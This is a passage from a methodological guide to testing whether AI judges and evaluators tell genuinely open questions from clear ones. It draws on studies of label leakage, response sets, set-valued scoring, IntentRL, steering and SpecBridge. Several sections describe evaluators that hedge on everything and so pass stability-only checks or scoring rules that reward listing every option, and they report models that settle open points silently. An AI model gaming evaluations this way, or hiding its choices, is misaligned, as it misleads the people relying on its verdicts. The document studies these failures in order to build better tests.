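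A tester can also measure how well surface features alone predict the items' labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict the labels in public collections used to test AI judges, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. In four collections that record which of two answers is better, the programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. These labels record which answer was preferred, not whether an item is open, so the numbers don't apply directly to tests of hedging.

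Another of their results is more worrying for matched pairs. In a collection where the labels recorded how each text had been produced, the programs matched 99.6% of the labels. The labels in a matched-pair test also record how the text was produced, because an item counts as clear when the tester has added the deciding fact. If adding that fact always makes the item longer, length alone may reveal the label.

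Limiting length isn't enough either. RewardBench, one of the public collections, requires the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, apparently so that judges can't succeed by preferring long answers. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then correct for 59.7% of pairs. In a test of hedging, the clear version should be longer than the open one about as often as it is shorter.

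The tester can run a similar program on a draft of the test. The program should receive the items singly or in pairs, whichever way the evaluator will receive them, because labels that are hard to guess from single items can be easy to guess from pairs, and vice versa. All versions of a case should go into either the program's training data or its test data. Otherwise the program may score well by recognizing details of the case, such as the name Ruth. If it still predicts the labels clearly better than chance, the items need rewriting.

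### Edits that should and shouldn't matter

An evaluator can pass a matched pair because it is unstable. If its response changes with any small change in wording, it will sometimes hedge on the vague version and commit on the emergency version by chance. The rewordings in the table test for this. Changing the son to a daughter shouldn't change the verdict, so an evaluator that starts hedging after that change shouldn't get credit for its answer about the son.

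Chen and colleagues generalize this by requiring a judge to keep its verdict after an irrelevant edit and change it after a relevant one. They show that doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. A blanket hedger gives the same response to everything, so it is perfectly stable but never reacts to a relevant edit. It would pass the many checks on AI judges that test only for stability.

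Their own experiment tested whether seven judges noticed that a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The relevant edits extended a claim to more cases, for instance from one river basin to all of them, or made it more forceful, for instance by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of the clauses. Each judge's threshold was set so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the relevant edits. The experiment didn't test hedging, but an evaluator with the same insensitivity would treat the vague and emergency versions alike.

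Writing a truly irrelevant edit was difficult. The model that produced the edits often padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. For 67% of an early batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the padding had changed the extent of the claim. Telling the model to stop didn't work. Once a program filtered out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about padded sentences so often that the researchers dropped the category. Adding filler to an open item to make it as long as its clear version is likely to cause similar trouble.

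### Checking that open items are open

Temkit's test set contains 63 items, and Temkit labelled a third of them ambiguous, meaning that either answer was defensible. When models saw these items without any earlier conversation, in 79% of cases the model gave the same yes or no every time it answered. The models didn't necessarily agree with one another, since two models could each be consistent and give opposite answers.

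Bad labels could explain this, because a model should be consistent on an item that is actually clear. Temkit had relabelled the items after a week and matched the original labels 95% of the time, but that shows only that one person's view was stable. Five outside raters agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote, they moved 10 of the 21 items labelled ambiguous to the clear group.

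The bad labels probably don't explain all of the consistency. Even if every model was consistent on all ten of those items, the models must have been consistent about 60% of the time on the other eleven to reach 79% overall. The models had to answer yes or no, so some may have found support for both answers and still given the same one each time. Others may have applied a fixed rule, such as rejecting any code with a visible flaw.

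Comparing the models with each other would help separate these explanations. If one model always says yes and another always says no, the item may well be open and both models too decisive. If they all say yes, either the item is clear or the models share a bias. The tester can't tell which from their answers, and has to go back to human raters, preferably with different backgrounds, and ask what other answers they would accept.

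This last question is the idea behind response sets, in which raters mark every verdict that they consider reasonable. Suppose that a share *a* of raters think cancelling was definitely wrong, and a share *b* think both verdicts are reasonable. If raters must choose one, and those who accept both choose "wrong" with probability *q*, then

share answering "wrong" = *a* + *qb*

A result of 60% could mean that 60% of raters firmly condemn Ruth and the rest firmly excuse her, or that every rater accepts both verdicts and 60% happened to pick "wrong". A unanimous result can also mislead. If every rater accepts both verdicts but gives Ruth the benefit of the doubt, *q* is 0, nobody answers "wrong", and an open item looks clear. In their 2025 paper on validating judges, Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices can't reveal their response sets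 unless the options include one for every possible set.

The same paper estimates what this can cost somebody who is choosing a judge. The case study used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and five models as judges. It didn't collect response sets. It started from existing forced choices, including a category that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", and assumed that some share of the raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic". The outcome depends heavily on that share:

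| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The percentages show how often each judge agreed with the human raters about whether to allow a comment. The paper's headline result, that the usual method can choose a judge that performs 34% worse, matches the row for 30%, because 55 is about 34% below 84. At 20% or less, the usual method chose the best judge. In that range, one of the measures based on response sets did badly. At 0%, it picked a judge that made the right decision only 6% of the time. So the case study shows that the missing information can matter a great deal, but not how much it mattered for these comments. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks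 and 9 commercial models, and reports losses of up to 31%.

Collecting response sets needn't be expensive. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item, with an option for "both are reasonable", was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. To test for hedging, a tester could call an item open only if, say, three-quarters of raters accept both verdicts, and clear only if the same share accept just one.

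### When people dispute the labels

Some items will fall between those thresholds, and some people will reject the labels on other items. One reader may think "something had come up" is a normal polite excuse, so Ruth did nothing wrong, while another may think a promise needs a better excuse. If the test's raters can't agree on which questions are open, it may seem unfair to mark an evaluator down for misjudging them.

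Matched pairs weaken this objection because people only have to agree on which version is clearer. Readers who disagree about the vague version can still agree that the emergency version is more settled. An evaluator that hedges equally often on both has missed that difference, wherever readers draw the line between open and clear.

Label errors also can't make a blanket hedger look selective. Suppose that a share *a* of the items labelled open are really clear, and a share *b* of those labelled clear are really open. If the evaluator treats the mislabelled items like others of their true kind, the measured discrimination is

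measured J = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true J

A blanket hedger has a true J of 0, so its measured J is also 0. An evaluator with a true J of 0.65 would score about 0.46 if 20% of the open labels and 10% of the clear ones were wrong. Random labeling errors therefore lower the scores of good evaluators but don't change those of blanket hedgers. This means a low score might come from bad labels. To check, the tester can give the same items and instructions to a new group of people and compute their J. If careful people also score close to 0, the test is faulty.

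Labeling errors lower pair scores more directly. If 20% of the open labels are wrong, an evaluator that judges every item correctly can pass at most 80% of the pairs.

Disputes over values are harder to handle, because there may be no fact about the case that settles them. People can know every detail of the question about leaving one patient paraplegic to save four others and still disagree. The tester can instead add a standard: "The hospital forbids any procedure that harms one patient to help another. Does its policy allow this one?" That version has a clear answer, but the question is now about what the policy allows rather than what is right. A correct answer shows that the evaluator can apply a rule, but not that it would take a position on a moral question with a clear answer, so a test also needs cases like Ruth's.

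Dropping every disputed item would make the labels safer, but it would leave only the most obvious cases. A better option is to keep the disputed items in a separate group and report whether the ranking of evaluators changes when those items count as open, count as clear, or are left out.

### Clear items that tempt an evaluator to hedge

A test can miss a serious hedging problem if its clear items are very easy, because almost any evaluator will condemn a driver who deliberately hits a pedestrian. In Zhao and colleagues' study of citation bias, one prompt made GPT-5.5 call nearly all of the subtler pairs ties, but it rarely stopped the model from choosing when one answer was plainly wrong. If the study had used only those easy pairs as its clear cases, the prompt would have looked almost harmless.

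A tester can make a clear item more tempting to hedge on in several ways. The tester can choose a subject that invites caution, such as by asking whether an essay on abortion contradicts itself when it plainly does. The tester can also make the deciding fact require a small inference, as in "she cancelled because the paramedics needed her son's medical history". Or the tester can add a detail that seems relevant but isn't strong enough to change the verdict. In the film version, for example, Ruth might have driven Omar to the airport once before.

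Each of these changes could make the item open by accident. If Ruth had driven Omar twenty times and he had never thanked her, some readers would begin to excuse her. Raters therefore have to check the difficult version again. The most useful items are clear to people but not to evaluators. Chen and colleagues' edits that deleted a word such as "may" come close to this, since the annotators mostly agreed that the claim had become stronger, but the judges changed their verdict only 21% of the time.

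An evaluator may also hedge on a difficult item because it can't work out the answer. The tester can check this by asking the same question in a separate conversation without the option to hedge. Repeating the question with different wording helps, since one right answer might be a guess. If the evaluator is right every time it has to choose, but says "it depends" when hedging is allowed, ignorance is unlikely to explain the hedge.

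## Scoring answers that list several options

An evaluator can also hedge by listing every verdict it considers possible. The penalties for a plain "it depends" treat all hedges the same, but a list of two options is more informative than a list of ten. A tester can instead check each listed option against the defensible verdicts. How well blanket listing scores then depends on how much the tester deducts for options that shouldn't be on the list.

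### Recall and precision over a list

Recall, or coverage, is the share of the valid answers that appear on the list. Precision is the share of the listed answers that are valid. Adding an option can raise recall but never lower it, so scoring only recall rewards evaluators for listing everything. Saparina and Lapata (2024) used both measures in *AMBROSIA*, a benchmark in which language models translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One of its 1,277 ambiguous questions is "What activities does each gym offer?", which could be a request for the activities that all the gyms share or for a separate list for each gym. Annotators also wrote each reading as a separate question, which produced 2,965 clear questions closely matched to the ambiguous ones.

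To score a response, a program runs the model's queries and compares the results with those of the reference queries. An ambiguous question has two or three reference queries. A model that writes only one of two valid queries has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. A clear question has one reference query, so recall is 1 if that query appears anywhere in the response. Precision is also 1 if the response contains only the right query, but it falls to 0.5 if the model adds one wrong query and to 0.2 if it adds four. AllFound is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model finds every valid query.

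Saparina and Lapata treat recall on ambiguous questions as their main measure, but one of their tests shows why recall isn't enough. In some runs, they took a model's five most probable queries for every question, whether ambiguous or clear. For CodeLlama-70B, this raised recall from 18% to 25% on ambiguous questions and from 44% to 56% on clear ones, compared with a prompt that asked for one query per interpretation. They didn't report precision for these runs because, they said, a fixed list of five would make the comparison unfair. If only one of the five queries can be valid for a clear question, precision on clear questions would have been about 11%, compared with 41% for the prompt.

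The five queries were mostly variations on one reading of an ambiguous question, so they almost never covered both readings. A long list of SQL queries can therefore still miss a valid answer, whereas an evaluator choosing among two or four verdicts can avoid this by naming them all.

Suppose an evaluator is given two items and must say, for each, which of four translations of a sentence is correct. In the open item, the sentence has two readings and two of the translations are defensible. In the clear item, only one translation is defensible. The table gives the scores for several strategies, including F1, which *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) used to score lists of answers to ambiguous questions.

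| Response | Open: recall | Open: precision | Open: F1 | Clear: recall | Clear: precision | Clear: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all four | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Names one valid option | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names exactly the valid options | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses one option (average) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An evaluator that lists all four options gets perfect recall on every item. On the open item, an evaluator that names only one of the two valid translations gets perfect precision, even though its answer is falsely decisive. F1 doesn't distinguish these two failures, because both score 0.67. On the clear item, F1 is 0.40 for listing all four options and 1 for naming only the valid one.

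When there are only two possible verdicts, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", precision on open items can't detect blanket hedging. Both verdicts are valid on those items, so an evaluator that always lists both has perfect recall and perfect precision. The hedging can be detected only on clear items, where one of the two verdicts is incorrect.

But precision on clear items depends on both whether the evaluator found the right answer and how much it added. Dividing average precision by average recall isolates the second. On a clear item with the right answer on the list, precision is 1 divided by the length of the list, so the ratio is the right answer's average share of the lists that contain it. For the evaluator that always lists four translations, this share is 25%. In *AMBROSIA* it was 94% for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama 3 70B, both long since replaced by newer models. Llama padded its correct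 answers more, even though its recall on clear questions was about the same as GPT-4o's.

### The doctor who always gives both diagnoses

The simplest way to penalize a long list on a clear item is to divide the credit by the list's length. Discounted accuracy gives 1/k to a list of k options that contains the right answer, and 0 to a list that doesn't. It is the same as precision when there is only one right answer. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) compares it with recall, which gives 1 to any list containing the right answer, however long.

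Under discounted accuracy, listing all four translations earns 0.25, the same as a random guess on average. Listing several options never earns more on average than naming only the one the evaluator considers most likely. If the evaluator gives its top two options probabilities of 60% and 20%, naming the first earns 0.60 on average, while naming both earns half of 0.80, or 0.40.

Some researchers consider this too harsh on caution. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, explain the objection with two doctors who diagnose patients as healthy or diseased. Doctor random picks a diagnosis by chance. Doctor vacuous always names both, which amounts to admitting ignorance. If the hospital earns money in proportion to discounted accuracy, both doctors earn it an average of 0.5 per visit, but doctor vacuous earns exactly 0.5 every time,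 while doctor random earns 1 or 0. A risk-averse manager prefers the steady income, so the score should favour doctor vacuous.

To build this preference into the score, Corani and Antonucci apply a utility function to the discounted accuracy of each item. A correct single diagnosis is still worth 1 and a wrong one 0, but a pair that contains the right diagnosis is worth between 0.65 and 0.80 instead of 0.50. Fitting a quadratic curve to each of those limits gives

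u65(z) = 1.6z − 0.6z²

u80(z) = 2.2z − 1.2z²

where z is discounted accuracy. (A footnote in the paper swaps the two formulas, but substituting z = 0.5 shows which is which.) *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes these coefficients as typical choices, and gives the principle behind them: under uncertainty, abstaining should be preferred to random guessing.

| Length of a list containing the right answer | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 | F1 |
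|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.475 | 0.40 |

Under these utilities, listing all four translations earns 0.36 or 0.475 on every clear item, while a random guess still averages 0.25. The utilities therefore restore part of the reward for blanket listing. An evaluator that always names one translation and is right 45% of the time does clearly better than chance, yet under u80 it scores below one that lists all four. F1 gives blanket listing a score between these two, so a tester who averages F1 over clear items rewards caution to a similar degree, perhaps unintentionally.

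An evaluator whose confidence is well calibrated can still score higher by choosing when to list several options. Adding a second option raises the expected score if it is more than a quarter as probable as the first under u80, or more than about 54% as probable under u65. With probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, it is best to name the first two options under u80, for an average score of 0.64, and only the first under u65, for 0.60. Listing all four scores lower under both measures.

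### When caution deserves a bonus

The story of the two doctors shows only that doctor vacuous is better than one who guesses. A doctor who always names one diagnosis and is right for 75% of patients would beat doctor vacuous under u65 but lose under u80. Most patients would presumably choose the doctor who names one diagnosis, unless a wrong diagnosis could do serious harm and another test could settle the question.

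The argument from steady income also weakens over many visits. Over 10,000 visits, doctor random's average would rarely stray more than 0.01 from 0.5, so a manager who cares about the hospital's total income has almost no reason to prefer doctor vacuous. The argument works if each mistake matters separately, as it does to the patient, but then the bonus should depend on the harm from a wrong diagnosis and the consequences of leaving the case undecided.

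A bonus is therefore justified when a wrong verdict is much worse than an unresolved one and somebody can act on the list, for instance by sending the case to a human reviewer. It is hard to justify when an evaluator must choose between pairs of chatbot answers millions of times and nobody reviews the ties. Corani and Antonucci say that in real applications the utility should come from discussion with the person making the decision.

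Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, published a procedure for this in September 2026. They use a score with one adjustable parameter, θ. A list of k options that contains the right answer earns

[θ + (1 − θ)/k] / k

and any other list earns 0. Setting θ to 1 gives discounted accuracy, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80. At 3, a correct pair earns as much as a correct single answer, so the useful range is from 1 to 3.

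The procedure finds a person's θ by asking which of two classifiers they prefer. Suppose one always gives a single answer and is right on 80% of items, while the other gives the right answer alone on 65% of items and as part of a pair on another 20%. When θ is 2, a correct pair earns 0.75, so both classifiers score 0.80. A person who prefers the cautious classifier must have a θ above 2, and one who prefers the other must have a θ below 2. Each comparison halves the range of possible values. In practice, the person sees the two classifiers' answers to actual items, such as pictures of clothes, because most people would find percentages hard to compare.

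In tests on six datasets, each comparison needed 4 to 12 items, and the five comparisons reported for each dataset needed 32 to 42 in total. That is a manageable amount of work, but no real person has done it yet. Lopes de Souza and colleagues simulated a user whose θ was exactly 1.4 and who always answered accordingly. Real people may be less consistent, or may care about more than the length of a list. In the paper's example of a picture of a car, somebody might prefer a list of three vehicles to the shorter list "car or some animal" because the vehicles belong together.

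Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, use the same family of scores and also let the end-user choose the parameter. They prove that, for any value between 1 and 3, every possible list is the best response to some state of uncertainty. Listing every option is best when all of them seem equally likely. An evaluator that knew nothing would be right to do this under such a score, but it would get the same total as one that listed every option without trying.

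The tester should fix the parameter before seeing any results, because its value can change which evaluator scores highest. Reporting plain discounted accuracy as well would show how much of a score comes from the bonus. These scores also assume one right answer, so they apply only to clear items and don't measure whether an evaluator lists both verdicts when both are defensible.

### Training a model to list interpretations

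A scoring rule has more influence once developers train a model on it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) does this with IntentRL, a method first posted in November 2025. The model reads a question and some context, reasons about what the question might mean, and gives up to five interpretations with an answer to each. The reinforcement learning reward is recall for ambiguous questions and precision for clear ones. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the reward for clear questions equals discounted accuracy.

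The experiments used Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, on two tasks, *AMBROSIA* and Abg-CoQA. Abg-CoQA is a set of conversations about short passages, in which a question such as "What is his name?" may refer to a husband or a son. Clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones in both training sets, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one. In the table, "imitation" means training the model to copy the reference answers, and the last column is precision divided by recall.

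| Task and training | Ambiguous: every valid answer found | Clear: recall | Clear: precision | Clear: right answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: prompt only | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 85% |
| SQL: imitation | 58.8% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 96% |
| SQL: IntentRL | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% | 84% |
| SQL: IntentRL, original mix | 9.2% | 84.5% | 81.7% | 97% |
| Conversation: prompt only | 45.5% | 77.7% | 40.6% | 52% |
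| Conversation: imitation | 20.3% | 77.6% | 70.6% | 91% |
| Conversation: IntentRL | 61.0% | 90.9% | 40.7% | 45% |
| Conversation: IntentRL, original mix | 15.5% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 100% |

On clear SQL questions, precision rose from 18.8% to 74.7%, mainly because the model wrote correct SQL more often rather than because it added fewer unnecessary interpretations. Recall rose just as steeply, and the right answer's share of the list stayed at about 85%. The starting precision was also unusually low. The untrained model got 56.3% of the clear questions right when the prompt asked for a query without mentioning interpretations.

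The SQL result is still good, because the model found every valid query for nearly three-quarters of the ambiguous questions without padding its answers to clear questions any more than before. Given the same prompt, GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, found every valid query for 8% of the ambiguous questions at low reasoning effort and 16% at high effort. On clear questions, the right answer's share of the list fell from 75% at low effort to 65% at high effort, so the extra reasoning also produced longer lists where they weren't needed.

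On clear conversational questions, IntentRL's precision stayed at about 41% while recall rose. The right answer's share of the lists that included it therefore fell from 52% to 45%, so a correct answer typically came with at least one wrong one. The scoring model compared answers by meaning and may have rejected some valid paraphrases. But it matched the right answer on 91% of the lists, so its strictness can't explain most of the extra answers.

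The training mix probably explains part of the problem. Suppose the model knows two possible answers to a question but can't tell whether the question is ambiguous. If it is, giving both answers earns 1 and giving one earns 0.5. If it is clear, giving both earns 0.5 and giving the right one alone earns 1. Listing both is the better choice whenever the chance that the question is ambiguous exceeds 50%. In the original conversational data, 11% of the questions were ambiguous, so a model with no other information should give one answer. After the rebalancing the figure was 75%, so the same model should list both. (The training algorithm rescales rewards among responses to the same question, so this is only a rough guide to what the model learns.)

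The runs with the original mix fit this account. Precision and recall on clear conversational questions were both 82.1%, which suggests that the model almost always gave a single answer. But the model found all the valid answers to only 15.5% of the ambiguous questions. Training with the original mix thus led to behavior close to false decisiveness, while training with the 3:1 mix brought back the padding. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clear questions dominate the original mix because they are easy and consistently give a strong reward for single answers. They don't report any mix between the two, although an even mix would be an obvious one to try.

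The mix can't be the whole explanation, because the SQL model had the same 3:1 ratio and padded much less. Saparina and Lapata point out that the untrained model already listed too many answers on conversational questions but not on SQL, and that the SQL reward was more reliable. A query either returns the right result or doesn't, but the conversational reward measured word overlap, so a correct answer in different words could earn very little. A third possibility is that ambiguity is easier to recognise in *AMBROSIA*, which has three recurring types, so the model doesn't need to rely on how common ambiguous questions are.

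Saparina and Lapata also tested the SQL model on AmbiQT, a benchmark it hadn't trained on. The model found every valid query for 49% of the questions, up from 9% before training. All of these questions are ambiguous, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also list alternatives for clear questions about unfamiliar databases.

### The safety argument for extra interpretations

Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that the conversational model sometimes treats clear questions as ambiguous. But they argue that in safety-critical uses, it is better to offer too many plausible interpretations than to commit silently to one that may be wrong.

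This argument is reasonable when a request might be ambiguous and the person who made it can see the list. If somebody asks an assistant to delete "the old backups" and two folders fit the description, naming both takes a few seconds and could save the data. The written interpretations help because the user can see what each option would do.

This argument is much weaker as a defence of the results on clear questions. On those questions, a single answer would have been correct, and the added answers were wrong according to the benchmark's labels. Some labels may have missed a second reading, but that would justify most of the padding only if a large share of the "clear" questions were ambiguous. Neither task was safety-critical. No users took part in the comparison, so the experiments don't show that people would notice and reject the wrong options.

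Frequent lists may reduce safety. If nearly every response offers several interpretations, a user can't tell from the list that a particular request needs attention, and may get into the habit of picking the first one. With an evaluator, a program often has to act on the output. If the evaluator lists both verdicts on a dangerous answer, the program needs another rule to decide whether to block it, and that rule might ignore the list.

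### Pushing a model towards lists without retraining it

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, November 2026) does report large effects on clear inputs. It concerns models that answer questions about images. "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men. On one of the two datasets, the model should then ask which man the user means, and on the other it should describe what each man is holding. If there is only one man, it should just answer.

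Riedler and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals while it writes, instead of retraining the models. They found the pattern by comparing the signals for responses that acknowledged the ambiguity with those for responses that picked one man. Adding the pattern makes the model more likely to ask for clarification or list the options, and subtracting it makes this less likely.

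Steering had little effect alone but a strong one when combined with a prompt that told the models what to do about ambiguity. Averaged over three models and both datasets, the combination led them to ask for clarification or list several options on 86.4% of the ambiguous inputs, but also on 66.3% of the clear ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was therefore only 0.20.

Qwen3-VL's results show that scoring a model only on ambiguous inputs can be misleading. On the dataset where the right response to ambiguity was a question, adding steering to the prompt raised the model's rate of asking on ambiguous inputs from 44% to 92%. But on the full test, where half the inputs were clear, the share it handled correctly fell from 63.0% to 51.3%, close to the 50% that a model would score by always asking.

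The full method adds a classifier that uses a model's internal signals to predict whether the input is ambiguous. Steering then encourages or discourages asking and listing based on that prediction. The models asked or listed on 73.6% of the ambiguous inputs and 17.0% of the clear ones, which raised discrimination to 0.57. Adding the classifier to steering raised the share of inputs handled properly from 59.0% to 77.0%, compared with an average of about 62% for the prompt alone.

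On the dataset that called for questions, most of the remaining errors coincided with a wrong classifier prediction, and the classifier was right 77% of the time. On the dataset that called for lists, the classifier was right 94% of the time, and most errors came from models that didn't respond the way they were steered to.

These figures measure whether a model listed several possibilities, not whether the list was accurate. A human annotator therefore compared some of the responses with the images. Of 50 responses per model to ambiguous questions, between 26 and 31 contained a list that matched the image, and another 9 to 16 contained a list with factual errors.

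## Checking that a hedge names what the answer depends on

An evaluator can hedge on ambiguous items without identifying what makes them ambiguous, for instance by reacting to vague wording. To check for this, a tester has to read the hedge, then supply the missing information and see how the evaluator responds.

### Three checks

An open item turns on a deciding fact, which is the missing detail or contested premise that would settle the verdict. When Ruth cancels Omar's lift to the airport because "something had come up at home", the deciding fact is what came up. The tester can check three things:

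1. The evaluator names the deciding fact.
2. It gives the verdict that follows from each value of that fact.
3. When the tester supplies the fact, it commits to that verdict.

Suppose one evaluator answers, "It depends on the circumstances, and reasonable people could see this differently." Another answers, "It depends on what came up. She did nothing wrong if it was an emergency, but she should have kept her promise if it could have waited." The tester then tells both that Ruth's son had collapsed.

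| Check | Generic hedge | Informed hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fact | Fails: "the circumstances" could be anything | Passes: what came up at home |
| Gives a verdict for each value | Fails: offers no verdict | Passes: not wrong in an emergency, wrong if it could wait |
| Commits when told | Fails: "That matters, but it still depends on the situation." | Passes: "Then she did nothing wrong." |

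An evaluator can pass some checks and fail others. If it hedges generically but gives the right verdict once it learns about the son, it can judge the case, but its hedge told the reader nothing useful. If it gives a fluent conditional answer but keeps hedging after learning about the son, it may have been repeating familiar wording. The tester also needs an answer key, because an evaluator could say that emergencies make cancelling wrong and then apply that mistaken rule consistently.

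An evaluator can pass the first check by luck if it lists every consideration. It might mention Ruth's reason along with the notice she gave, the length of the friendship, the price of a taxi and Omar's flight. The second check makes this harder, since five facts with two values each have 32 combinations. The tester can also ask the evaluator for the one fact that matters most.

### SpecBridge

The most developed test of this kind, SpecBridge, concerns database queries. Xu, Lin and Ma released it in November 2026 with *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* to study what they call silent choices, where a model settles an open point in a request without telling the user.

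One request in the study is for "the average rental price per day" of a group of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices ($3 and $1) gives $2.00. Dividing the average price ($6) by the average rental period (four days) gives $1.50. All four models in the study computed the first figure. Two of their answers mentioned the choice, and only one also included a query for the second figure.

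Each of the 204 request sets contains three requests that differ in one such choice. The open request leaves the choice unsettled, and the two specific requests each ask for a different interpretation. Most of the choices concern whether to average rows or groups, whether to count records or distinct things, what to do with missing values, whether a cutoff includes its own value, and how to handle ties. Xu and colleagues took the types of choice from questions that models had failed on existing benchmarks. Models wrote and reviewed the requests, and 307 sets passed the automatic checks. Two of the researchers then read every set without seeing any results and kept 232. Finally, the team removed types of choice on which the benchmarks' own reference answers almost never differ, which left 204 sets.

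The model's instructions for every request were to supply a query, state any important assumption that the request didn't settle, and add queries for other supported interpretations without inventing interpretations. Xu and colleagues scored the responses on four measures, each of which detects a different kind of evasion.

| Measure | Requests | What the model must do | Evasion it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
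| Correct computation | Specific | Compute the interpretation requested | Pointing out choices that it can't carry out |
| Both returned | Open | Supply a correct query for each interpretation | Warning of ambiguity without answering |
| Choice named | Open | Say that the request leaves the choice open | Adding a query without telling the user why |
| False alarms | Specific | Not raise the choice that the wording settles | Raising the choice every time |

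A blanket hedger that always gave both queries and a warning would get full marks on the open requests but raise a false alarm on every specific one. The first measure also distinguishes models that can't compute an interpretation from models that can but leave it out, by checking whether they compute it correctly on request.

### Silence instead of blanket hedging

The study tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All four answered between 80% and 98% of the specific requests correctly. On the open requests, Xu and colleagues looked at the sets in which a model could compute both interpretations. Sonnet returned both in 58% of these sets, Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and Luna in 15%. The models named the choice in 38% to 70% of all 204 sets.

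Each model called a settled choice open in at most one of 204 responses. Discrimination, the naming rate minus the false-alarm rate, was therefore between about 0.37 and 0.70. It fell short of 1 almost entirely because the models did not mention the open choice in some open requests. In 72% to 94% of the cases where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone.

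The false-alarm measure slightly undercounts false alarms because it covers only the choice that a set tests. Depending on the model, 4 to 20 of the 204 responses offered an alternative on some other point. Even if all of these counted, the rate would stay at or below about 10%. The instruction not to invent alternatives may also have reduced false alarms, and perhaps led the models to offer fewer alternatives on open requests too.

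Models often named the choice between two interpretations but gave the answer for only one. This happened in 10% to 65% of the sets where a model named the choice and could compute both interpretations, depending on the model. Such a response passes the first check on a hedge's content but fails the second.

Models were most likely to miss choices that the wording didn't hint at. Sonnet returned both interpretations in 68% of the sets about whether to average rows or groups, but in only one of 22 sets about ties. Nothing in a request for the ten most-stocked films suggests that dozens might share tenth place. Models did much better on cutoffs, where most requests contained the word "cutoff" or "threshold" but didn't specify whether the value itself counted.

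Ordinary benchmarks accept only one interpretation of each question, so models have little reason to mention which one they chose. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in the BIRD benchmark with two valid interpretations that lead to different answers. The models' accuracy on these questions was 25% by the official key and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct.

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called Decide-Then-Answer, in which one call lists the interpretations of a request and each interpretation then gets its own call. They report that it returned every interpretation for 63 percentage points more of the open requests than a system that gives a single answer, but that baseline could only score zero because it can't return two interpretations. Compared with a prompt that already asks for a query per interpretation, the gain was about 13 points for both Sonnet and Sol. The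 first call also listed more than one interpretation for 10% to 14% of the specific requests. As with the factual questions in Su and Cardie's study, telling a model to look for ambiguity seems to make it find some where there is none, although accuracy on the specific requests didn't suffer here.

### Supplying the deciding fact

Xu and colleagues also tested ways to tell a model which interpretation the user wants. Adding one clause to the otherwise unchanged open request worked as well as the original specific request, with 80.7% of queries correct. When a model rewrote the request to include the choice, accuracy fell by 8.5 or 10.5 points, depending on the kind of rewriting. The rewrite usually kept the choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.

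A tester who supplies a deciding fact should likewise keep the item word for word and add the fact in a new sentence. If a model instead rewrites Ruth's story around the collapsed son and drops the promise, the new verdict no longer shows how the evaluator used the fact.

As with matched versions of a case, the tester should supply each value of the fact. The tester should also supply an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of Ruth's car, as a control. An evaluator that stops hedging after any new sentence and picks a verdict by coin flip has a 25% chance of getting both the emergency and the film right, but it always fails the control.

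The tester should also start a new conversation for each follow-up. If the evaluator can still see its earlier statement that an emergency would excuse Ruth, it only has to repeat the half of that statement that fits the follow-up. In a new conversation, it has to judge the case again, and the tester can compare that judgment with the earlier statement.

### What moral verdicts would need

Database queries suit this design because a program can run them and compare the results. For a moral or evaluative verdict, people would have to create the answer key by judging each version of the case, and some will still disagree after learning the fact.

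The specific requests would be harder to write. SpecBridge generates them from a complete description of the query, but a story about a promise always leaves some details out. An evaluator told about the collapsed son could still ask whether a neighbour was already looking after him, and raters would have to decide whether that question is a false alarm or a fair point.

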